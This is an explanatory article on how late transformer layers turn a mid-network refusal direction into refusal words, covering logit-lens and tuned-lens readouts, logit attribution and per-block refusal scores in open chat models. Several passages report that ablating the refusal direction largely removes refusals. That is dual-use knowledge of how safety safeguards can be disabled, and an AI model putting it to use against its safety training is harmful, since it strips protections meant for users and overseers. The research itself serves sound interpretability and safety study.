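# How late layers turn the refusal direction into refusal phrases

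## The refusal direction and the layers that come after it

A chat model refuses when it declines a request, usually with a stock opening such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Developers train this behaviour into the model after its main training run, so that it answers ordinary questions but declines requests for help with causing harm. In 2024 researchers found that in many open chat models, the strength of one internal signal, the refusal direction, largely determines whether the model refuses. They usually detected the signal around the middle of the network, many layers before the model outputs any words. There is less research on how the remaining layers turn the signal into words.

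### From a prompt to the first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat models are mostly decoder-only transformers: for each token of the text so far the model holds a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. Interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from this and earlier positions, and then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or small feed-forward network) works on each position by itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, which gives

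$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, in which whatever one block adds stays available to every later block unless some block cancels it. A signal that appears in layer 12 can therefore matter in layer 30.

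After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. The unembedding is linear, so if we treat the normalization's scaling factor as a constant, the logit of a word like "I" is the sum of contributions from the starting vector, each attention head and each MLP block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

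The model uses the final vector at each position to score candidates for the next token. Attention only runs backwards, so the last position of the prompt is the only one with access to all of it, and its vector produces the first token of the reply. In a chat model, this position comes after the user's last word because a chat template wraps the user's message in markers. The closing markers, which Arditi and colleagues call post-instruction tokens, signal the start of the assistant's turn. Whether the reply opens with "I" or "Sure" depends on the vector at the last of these markers. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first, so the equivalent position for them is the answer boundary, just before the first visible token of the answer. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) take their measurements there in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*.

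### The direction and the evidence for it

A direction in the residual stream is simply a fixed vector. The component of a state along it is one number, the dot product of the state with a unit-length copy of that vector. To find a direction connected with refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each group at a given layer and position, and subtracted:

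$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)},$$

where $\mu$ is the harmful mean and $\nu$ the harmless one. The method goes by the name difference-in-means. It yields a candidate for every layer and every post-instruction position, and the team kept one per model, judging candidates by their effect on refusal over a separate set of prompts.

The researchers also required the chosen layer to be in the first 80% of the network. They wanted an abstract direction, and one close to the output may be little more than the direction for the word "I", so that removing it would only stop the model from producing that word. They chose layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, layer 14 of 28 in Gemma 7B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The earliest choice relative to network depth was layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, with almost three quarters of the network after it. The rule guarantees some distance between the chosen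 layer and the output, so the gap is partly a result of the method, but most of the chosen layers are well before the 80% limit.

The test involved removing the direction and adding it in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction from the stream largely eliminated these refusals. Adding it at the layer it came from made models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The added vector was the same for every prompt and contained nothing about yoga, so the rest of the network must have combined it with the topic to produce a fluent refusal tailored to the request.

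Arditi and colleagues present their result as an existence proof. They caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might equally represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name. Newer models could also behave differently. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the chain of thought also carries part of the refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, so the state at the end of the prompt does not alone determine whether the model refuses.

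Later work casts doubt on the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some called for safety refusals; others asked for things the model is unable to do, or were too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B the cosine similarity between two such directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them raised refusal in much the same way, on harmful and benign prompts alike. The manner of refusing varied with the direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that goes further and finds cones of directions, any of which can control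 refusal. It seems safest to treat the difference-in-means vector as one of many directions that control refusal well. The finding by Joad and colleagues matters more for the later layers, because it means that quite different inputs to those layers can lead to the same choice between refusing and complying and still affect the wording.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction could lead models to treat it as harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. In the open-weight model GPT-OSS, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.16 according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), so a model that detects harm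 does not necessarily refuse.

### Three stages, one of them obscure

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a post from a two-week project in the MATS research training programme, describes the mechanism these results suggest. In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether to refuse. In the middle layers, it writes the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread the signal over many token positions. Something in the later layers reads the signal, and if it is strong, the model enters a "refusal mode" and produces text such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

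Arditi and colleagues had concentrated on the second stage. The post examines the first, in the small model Gemma-2-2B. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, for instance, it identifies an early-layer feature for infectious disease that pushes the model towards refusal. The post describes the first and third stages as "poorly understood". Arditi's team had acknowledged the same gap when they announced their result in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They had first tried to trace a refusal circuit component by component, but found only its rough outlines, and they turned to directions because the outlines explained so little.

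In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) extracted the refusal direction in four newer open models and tested which blocks write it. Between 28 and 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer accounted for at least 88% of the direction's measured effect on refusal. Attention blocks supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and some MLP blocks wrote against the direction. All of these blocks come before the layer where the researchers measured the direction, but the third stage begins after that layer.

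The refusal signal could reach the output in two ways. It could stay unchanged in the residual stream until the unembedding converts it into higher logits for refusal words. Or later blocks could read it and write something new to the stream that raises those logits. Both could also happen together. Applying the unembedding to intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens, gives a first hint of which route matters, but distinguishing them properly requires stricter definitions of "read" and "write".

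### What it takes to read a direction, and to write one

A block reads a direction if its output depends on the component of its input along that direction, and writes a direction if its output has a component along it. A block can do one without the other. The interesting blocks in the third stage would be those that read the refusal direction and write towards the unembedding vectors of words like "I" and "sorry".

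An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each can read in two places. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, which treats vectors as rows, a head with internal width $d_h$ adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$, called the QK (query-key) circuit, sets the weights $a_{ij}$, which determine how much the head takes from each position. The matrix $W_{OV}$, called the OV (output-value) circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable.

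If a head's $W_{QK}$ responds to the refusal direction $r$, a stronger $r$ signal at the last position shifts the head's attention to other parts of the prompt. A stronger signal at an earlier position can also draw more attention to that position. The OV matrix can act on $r$ without any shift in attention. It converts each unit of $r$ at the positions the head already attends to into a unit of $rW_{OV}$, and if $rW_{OV}$ lies along the unembedding vector for "I", the logit of "I" goes up. A head can do either of these without the other. Many heads presumably do neither, since each works in a small subspace of the stream (often 64 or 128 dimensions) and its matrices may not respond to $r$.

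The basic unit of an MLP block is the neuron. Its input vector $w_{in}$ detects a pattern in the input $x$, and the neuron adds $g(x \cdot w_{in})\, w_{out}$ to the stream, where $w_{out}$ is its output vector and $g$ is a nonlinear function. A simple common choice of $g$ is ReLU, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose that each unit of the refusal direction $r$ contributes 0.3 to a ReLU neuron's input and everything else in the stream contributes −2. With a refusal component of 5, the total is −0.5 and the neuron adds nothing. With a component of 10, the total is 1 and the neuron adds $w_{out}$, which may point in a very different direction from $r$, for example towards "sorry". A neuron can therefore turn a graded signal into something closer to a switch, which OV copying cannot do when the attention weights are fixed. Current models also normalize the stream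 before every block, so for both neurons and OV copying, the same amount of $r$ has less effect when the rest of the stream is large.

### Measuring refusal at a single token

The most accurate way to learn whether a model refuses is to let it write a full reply and then classify the reply. That is slow, particularly for large models and long lists of prompts. It also gives only a yes or a no, so it can miss a change to one block that shifts the odds of refusing without changing the answer.

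Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model begins its refusals with very few different tokens: mostly "I" in Gemma and Llama-3, "I" or "As" (for "As an AI") in Qwen. They therefore take the set $\mathcal{R}$ of such tokens, add up the probabilities the model gives them as the first token of the reply, and convert the total to log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

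A probability of 50% scores 0, 90% scores about 2.2 and 99.9% about 6.9, so the score clearly separates probabilities that are all close to 1. Computing it takes one pass through the network. When the team added each model's refusal direction on harmless validation prompts, the average score was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, which corresponds to a probability of about 53%.

"Refusal score" has become a loose name for numbers of this sort, which set refusal tokens against other tokens. (Arditi and colleagues call theirs a "refusal metric" and keep "refusal score" for a phrase check on full replies.) Weng and colleagues use a version that compares refusal tokens with a chosen set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens, leaving out the rest of the vocabulary. With $z_t(h)$ for the logit that token $t$ would get if the residual state $h$ went straight through the final normalization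 and the unembedding, their Refusal Evidence Score is

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t(h)} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t(h)}.$$

Because $h$ can come from any depth, they can compute the score before and after a block and take the difference as that block's contribution.

Any score of this kind only approximates whether the model refuses. "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help", and Arditi and colleagues show a reply that starts as a refusal but then supplies the harmful content. The score works as well as it does because chat models tend to commit to refusing or complying within the first few tokens. It needs more care with reasoning models, whose refusals are less formulaic. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 replies from their reasoning model by hand and found that a list of stock refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals.

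## What intermediate states say when decoded into words

The logit lens offers a first test of how the refusal signal reaches the output. A word such as "sorry" should be readable as soon as the refusal direction appears if the direction is itself close to that word, but only after later blocks if those blocks have to produce it.

### The logit lens and its distortions

The technique first appeared in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual state entering layer $\ell$ at some position, and let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to it. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token, and the model's logits are

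$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k\Big).$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$z^{\text{lens}}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The researcher runs the model as usual, saves the state at layer $\ell$, applies the final normalization, takes the dot product with every token's row of the unembedding matrix and sorts the results. This requires no training and doesn't change the model.

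Using the logit lens on GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that very early layers often decoded to nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers decoded to words of roughly the right kind, then converged on the model's actual prediction, often well before the end. The post suggests that the method works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and because training penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the states in one coordinate system, but neither guarantees it. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the logit lens would then return nonsense. Even in GPT-2, a predicted word can appear very late. When a text repeated the phrase leading up to "plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last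 few layers.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, documented failures of the logit lens in several models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

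Belrose and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. The later layers do not add zero on average, so leaving them out shifts the state away from anything the unembedding normally receives. And the same feature can point in different directions at different depths, which they call representational drift. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

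$$z^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the tuned lens, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained to make the readout match the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This makes the readout much more accurate at early layers, but it also changes what is being measured, which matters a great deal for refusal. The raw logit lens shows which tokens a state already points towards in the output coordinates, whereas the tuned lens shows which tokens can be predicted from the state using a learned translation, even if the model has not yet done any such translation itself.

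### Does the refusal direction spell a refusal?

*Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT* compares the refusal direction directly with the vocabulary. Daniel Tan wrote it informally as part of an application to the MATS programme, and calls it a "largely negative result" because the search for a compact refusal circuit failed. Gemma 2B IT is a small chat model with 18 layers. Most of the experiments use three pairs of instructions that differ by a single token within each pair, such as a plan to start a gang and a plan to start a business. This matching removes differences in grammar and length, but the sample is very small, and Tan doubts that the findings apply to refusal in general. The next two tests depend less on this sample because they compare the direction with the model's weights.

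On the three pairs, the gap in the refusal component between harmful and harmless prompts opened between layers 3 and 12 and then stayed much the same. Tan's refusal score is the logit of "I" minus the mean of all other logits, and it rose almost in proportion to the component. The simplest explanation would be that the unembedding turns the direction straight into "I". If $r$ is the direction at unit length, $w_t$ the unembedding row of token $t$, $c$ the component along $r$ in the final state and $s$ the scaling factor of the final normalization, the direct contribution to the token's logit is

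$$\Delta z_t = \frac{c}{s}\,\lVert w_t \rVert \cos(r, w_t).$$

Tan computed the cosine between the refusal direction and the unembedding row of every token in the vocabulary. The largest absolute value was about 0.06. Gemma 2B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Among some 256,000 random rows, one per token, the largest would be around 0.1. This comparison is rough because real unembedding rows are not random, but the refusal direction seems no closer to any token than a random direction would be. It is therefore very unlikely that the direction works by being a near-copy of the row for "I" or "sorry". Its direct contribution is still not exactly zero, because a large component along the direction or a long unembedding row can partly make up for a small cosine.

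A direction can also affect the output without pointing at any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unembedding has an effective null space, a small set of directions that barely change any logit. In GPT-2 Small, this space covers roughly a dozen of the 768 dimensions. Certain neurons in the final layer write almost entirely into it. Their output makes the state longer, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its top token rarely changes. To confirm this effect, Stolfo and colleagues held the normalization's scale fixed. This removed much of these neurons' influence but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B.

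Tan therefore measured how much of the refusal direction lies in the space of the 20 directions that affect Gemma's logits least. It was about 10% of the direction's length, no more than for a random vector, which in 2,048 dimensions has on average about $\sqrt{20/2048} \approx 0.099$ of its length in any 20-dimensional subspace. So the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's confidence through the normalization any more than a random vector would. Such an effect would contribute little to refusals anyway, because moving all the logits closer together does little to put "I" ahead of "Sure".

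Since both direct routes are largely ruled out in this model, some later block has to read the refusal direction and write something else. The logit lens can miss such a step completely, as a small invented example shows. The stream has three dimensions, and there is no normalization. The refusal direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the unembedding rows for "I", $(0, 1, 0)$, and "Sure", $(0, 0, 1)$. One late MLP neuron reads the first coordinate, activates by the amount that this coordinate exceeds 4, and adds its activation to the second coordinate.

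| Case | State before the neuron | Logits of "I" and "Sure" by logit lens | Neuron's activation | Final state | Final logits of "I" and "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | (8, 1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 4 | (8, 5, 3) | 5 and 3 |
| Harmless prompt | (2, 1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 0 | (2, 1, 3) | 1 and 3 |
| Harmful prompt, refusal component set to 0 | (0, 1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 0 | (0, 1, 3) | 1 and 3 |

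Before the neuron acts, the readout is the same in every row, with "Sure" ahead of "I". After it acts, the harmful prompt gives "I" a probability of 88% (if these are the only two tokens), entirely because of its refusal component. Someone who decoded the state one layer too early would conclude that the model was about to comply. A tuned lens could avoid this mistake if its translator added (2/3)x − 4/3 to the second coordinate, where x is the first coordinate. It would then reproduce the final logits for both the harmful and the harmless prompt, because it would in effect compute the neuron's contribution in advance. In a real network, many neurons and attention heads together produce this effect, and Tan found no small set of them that accounts for it.

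*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a direction from late in the network decodes into the opening words of refusals. The direction comes from a linear probe at layer 28 of Qwen3-1.7B that separates questions the model declined from questions it answered wrongly. The ten tokens that score highest along it are all variants of "as", the most common opening of these refusals, and the eleventh is "there", the second most common. A direction for whether the answer was correct, taken from layer 18, showed no such pattern. The model refused these questions for lack of knowledge, and the study did not test whether the direction matches the one for safety refusals, so the contrast with Tan's result is only suggestive. The finding does fit the concern about output words that led Arditi and colleagues to exclude the last fifth of the network.

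Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, decoded both kinds of refusal in the same models. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that calls for refusal because the model cannot know the answer, one that calls for refusal on safety or privacy grounds, and an answerable counterpart to each. Their procedure applies the logit lens to the state at the last prompt token, averages the logits over each group, and subtracts the average for the answerable counterparts:

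$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h(x_i^{\text{refused}})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h(x_i^{\text{answered}})\big).$$

The subtraction removes any token preference that the lens has on both groups. In a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Son and colleagues had trained further on both knowledge and safety refusals, the final-layer shift common to the two kinds promoted "sorry", "regret" and "currently" and suppressed "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the two shifts separated words like "presently" on the knowledge side from "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. They kept only words of 3 to 18 letters, so "I" and "As" could not have appeared in the list however strongly the shift promoted them. They treat the scores as an aid to interpretation, not as estimates of what the model will write.

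Their layer-by-layer measurements suggest that the reason for a refusal forms in later layers than the refusal itself. The shifts for the two kinds of refusal were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. Along an axis that captures what is specific to knowledge refusals, both shifts stayed near zero for most of the network and separated only in the final layers. The team took that axis from the final layer, which could partly explain why the separation appeared so late. When they repeated the measurement with axes from earlier layers, the separation was still concentrated in the late layers.

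### The layer at which refusal words take the lead

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, used the logit lens to follow refusal words through the layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer model, at the last prompt position. The first layers decoded to meaningless tokens. Layers from around 16 to 24 decoded to words with a positive tone for normal requests and a negative tone for harmful ones, and later layers turned these into the opening tokens of an answer or a refusal. The base model, which had no safety training, lacked the middle step and decoded to formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of request. In both base and chat models, simple classifiers could still tell harmful from normal requests with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to recognize harmful requests during pretraining, and that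 safety training then links this recognition to negative words and finally to a refusal.

The study also measured how consistently the same five tokens ranked highest in the middle-layer readouts across different harmful prompts. Across seven chat models, those with greater consistency tended to give fewer harmful replies to adversarial prompts, with a correlation of −0.81. Seven models is a small sample, and the raw logit lens is least reliable in the kind of layers where the emotional words appeared. The comparison with the base model helps a little, because a distortion built into the architecture should appear in both the base and chat models. But calling the middle step emotional may read too much into it, because the negative words could simply be the ones whose unembedding rows lie nearest to a signal for harm.

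In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) give a more precise account of individual words. They mainly present a method for preserving refusals when a model samples its words more randomly, but they also used the logit lens to find out why the first few tokens are enough to recognize a refusal. They studied 17 refusals of harmful requests by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 blocks (here a block is a whole layer, attention and MLP together). All 17 opened with "I'm sorry, but I". In each, they tracked the ranks of two tokens the model had written, the third ("sorry") and the seventh, where the refusing clause begins ("cannot", the "can" of "can't", or the "don" of "don't").

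At block 18, none of these tokens ranked first. By block 22, "sorry" ranked first in 14 of the 17 replies and the seventh token in 10. By block 23, "sorry" ranked first in all 17. At the final block, the seventh token ranked first in 15. This is slightly odd, since the readout there should match the model's output, but near-ties or rounding may explain the other two.

Howard and colleagues plot ten of the replies block by block, chosen by prompt number to cover nine categories of harm. The seventh token was "cannot" in five of them: two on harassment or discrimination and one each on privacy, expert advice and government decision-making. It was "can" in the four on malware, physical harm, fraud and adult content, and "don" in the one on economic harm. "Sorry" first became the top-ranked token at block 22 or 23 in all ten replies. The block at which the seventh token became top-ranked varied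 more, from 19 to 27 in nine of the ten.

These readouts come from replies that had already begun. When the network ranked "sorry" first, the text already contained "I'm", and by the seventh token it contained "I'm sorry, but I". The measurements therefore show how late the next word reaches the top of the readout once a refusal is under way. It is unclear whether this lateness is specific to refusal, since ordinary words can also reach the top of a raw readout late, as "plasma" did in GPT-2. A comparison with harmless replies would help settle this.

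The outcome could be predicted much sooner, before the model had written any of its reply. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would refuse when it always chose its top-ranked token. The classifier's AUROC was 0.992 to 0.996 in seven models. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one.)

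The tuned lens shows refusal words emerging at much earlier layers. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the models had to answer in their own words, the probability of the token that opens a refusal, typically "I", rose gradually from about layer 11. It rose more for questions the model usually refused than for those it never refused, so the increase is not just due to "I" being a common first word. When the same questions came with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter, the refusal token's probability stayed near zero at every layer, so dangerous subject matter alone was evidently not enough to raise it. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply instead, at layers 15 to 18 in Llama and 22 to 25 in Qwen.

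Layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B is about a third of the way through the network, while block 22 of Qwen2.5-7B is almost four fifths of the way. Part of this difference comes from the models, the positions in the text and the thresholds, since a token's probability starts to rise well before the token ranks first. But the two lenses would probably give different results even on the same replies. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the refusal direction in Llama also peaks at layer 11, and a tuned lens can learn to translate that direction into "I" as soon as it appears. The raw lens cannot show the word until the residual stream contains something close to the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Both results are consistent with a network that has a usable refusal signal by the middle layers and turns it into words much later.

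Reasoning models reveal a more basic limit of any lens of this kind, which is that it decodes only the next token. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many replies to harmful requests from two DeepSeek-R1 models and found that the vast majority began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. At the end of such a prompt, an accurate readout of the final layer would show "Okay" whether the model went on to refuse or comply.

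### Readouts and causes

Decoding can show when a word becomes readable, and comparing layers narrows down where the network wrote it, but neither shows what caused the writing. If "sorry" becomes the top-ranked word between blocks 18 and 22, something in those blocks may have read the refusal direction, but it may equally have read a separate signal for harm, or the word "I'm" just before it. A block may also have lowered the score of a competing word without changing the score of "sorry". Howard and colleagues similarly caution that their own figures do not locate the point where the model decides to refuse.

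Tan got a similarly misleading result when he tracked the refusal score through Gemma's layers. He projected each state onto what he calls the pullback direction, the unembedding row for "I" minus the average of all other rows. Most of the score seemed to build up in the early layers, before there was much refusal signal to read. Tan attributes this to "I" being a natural way to begin any sentence, so the early layers favour it whatever the request. Subtracting the readout for the matched harmless prompt removed this effect, and what remained grew mainly after layer 12. Tan also warns against treating the pullback direction as a cause. Unlike the refusal direction, it is only a convenient measure of how strongly the output favours "I".

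Interventions can test whether a readout relies on the same features as the model. For the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the readout, then removed them from the model's states. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. Those experiments used general text. A similar test for refusal would have to change the refusal signal and check whether "I" and "sorry" change in both the readout and the reply.

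## Which late blocks raise the scores of refusal words

The logit lens can show, to within a few layers, where the score of a word like "sorry" rises. Direct logit attribution goes further by dividing the word's final logit among the individual blocks.

### Dividing a logit among blocks

Take the last position of the prompt. Let $x_0$ be its starting vector, and let $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ be the vectors that the attention and MLP blocks of layer $\ell$ add there. After $L$ layers, the state $x_L$ is the sum of all of these. The final normalization divides it by its size $\rho$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If we absorb the gains into the unembedding row $w_t$ of token $t$, the token's logit is

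$$z_t = \frac{w_t \cdot x_L}{\rho} = \frac{w_t \cdot x_0}{\rho} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{w_t \cdot a_\ell}{\rho} + \frac{w_t \cdot m_\ell}{\rho}\right).$$

Each term in the brackets is the direct logit attribution of one block. An MLP term splits into neurons, and an attention term splits into heads and the positions each head copied from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the attention split to measure how much two sources of text in a prompt contribute to the first token of the reply.

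Attribution identifies the blocks that directly raise the scores of refusal words, but not the earlier blocks whose output they depend on. In the invented three-dimensional network from the previous section, "I" had a logit of 5 on the harmful prompt. Attribution splits this into 1 from the state before the neuron and 4 from the neuron. It assigns none of the logit to the block that supplied the 8 units of refusal direction, although without them the model would have output "Sure".

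The sum is exact for a given run because the run fixes $\rho$. But a term only approximates the effect of removing its block, since removal would also change $\rho$. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. They compared each attention head's attribution for the correct next token with the actual change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and normalized again. On average, the two differed by about 49% of the size of the actual change. The difference disappeared in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalization.

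Comparing tokens with each other removes some of this error. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, recommends measuring a token's lead over its strongest competitor, because a shift shared by all logits doesn't change the difference. Refusal scores are based on a similar comparison. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out another limit, which is that the terms add up in logits but not in probabilities. The neuron's 4 units raise the probability of "I" from 12% to 88%, but another 4 would add less than 12 percentage points.

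Raw attributions also need a baseline, as Tan's misleading early-layer scores for "I" in Gemma 2B IT showed. His correction, subtracting the value for the matched harmless prompt, works for a single block with output $c$ too:

$$\frac{w \cdot c^{\text{harmful}}}{\rho^{\text{harmful}}} - \frac{w \cdot c^{\text{harmless}}}{\rho^{\text{harmless}}},$$

where $w$ is his pullback direction.

Tan broke down the score of "I" by block and found that many blocks contributed, with no small group standing out. Attention blocks raised the score a lot, while the MLP in layer 14 lowered it. The attention result confused him, because replacing late attention outputs with those from harmless prompts had not destroyed refusal. Late attention may raise "I" by similar amounts on both kinds of prompt, so that swapping its outputs changes little.

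### Before-and-after scores in 18 pairs of models

Weng and colleagues applied a related measurement to 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and the instruct model its developers post-trained from it. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones with closely matched wording.

They used their Refusal Evidence Score, $\mathrm{RES}(h)$, which sets refusal tokens against compliance tokens in the logit lens readout of a state $h$. The refusal list contains "I", "sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "apologize" and "won't". The compliance list contains "Sure", "Here", "First", "To", "Step" and "Let's". (Some words appear both with and without a capital.) A block's Refusal Writing Score is the change in RES when the block adds its output:

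$$\mathrm{RWS}^{A}_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell),$$

$$\mathrm{RWS}^{M}_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell).$$

Weng and colleagues, like Tan, subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They call the result $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$. A module's net writing is the sum of its $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ over all layers.

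Unlike plain attribution, these scores depend on the state that the block adds to. The lens normalizes the state again at every depth, so a block can change the score without writing towards any listed word. Suppose refusal words lead by 2, and a block adds a long, unrelated vector that doubles the length of the state. The lead falls to 1, so the block scores −1, while plain attribution would give it 0. The scores also depend on the state because RES sums exponentials, which lets the highest logit in each list dominate. A block that raises "unable" slightly but leaves it far below "I" scores almost nothing.

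The scores still add up as plain attributions do, summing over all blocks to the final RES minus the starting RES. In an instruct model, harmful and harmless prompts end with the same template token, so the starting values cancel and the gaps sum to the gap in the final score. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, net writing was −0.05 for attention and 12.32 for MLPs, so practically all of the final gap of 12.27 came from MLP updates. A gap of that size makes the odds of refusal words over compliance words roughly 200,000 times higher on harmful prompts.

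MLP net writing exceeded attention net writing in all 18 instruct models. Post-training increased MLP net writing in all 18 pairs but attention net writing in only 12. Layers also cancelled each other less after post-training. Weng and colleagues measure this cancellation by dividing a module's total negative $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ by its total positive $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$. For MLPs, the ratio fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.32 in instruct models. For attention, it fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so the negative contributions still outweighed the positive ones.

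A module could get a high score just by producing large outputs. To check for this, the team repeated the measurement with 16 pairs of control lists. Half of them used random tokens, and half used tokens whose unembedding rows had similar lengths to the originals. Specificity is the positive writing for the real lists divided by the median for the control lists. It rose from 1.10 in base models to 4.20 for MLPs, and from 0.77 to 1.63 for attention, so neither module in base models favoured refusal words much more than arbitrary ones.

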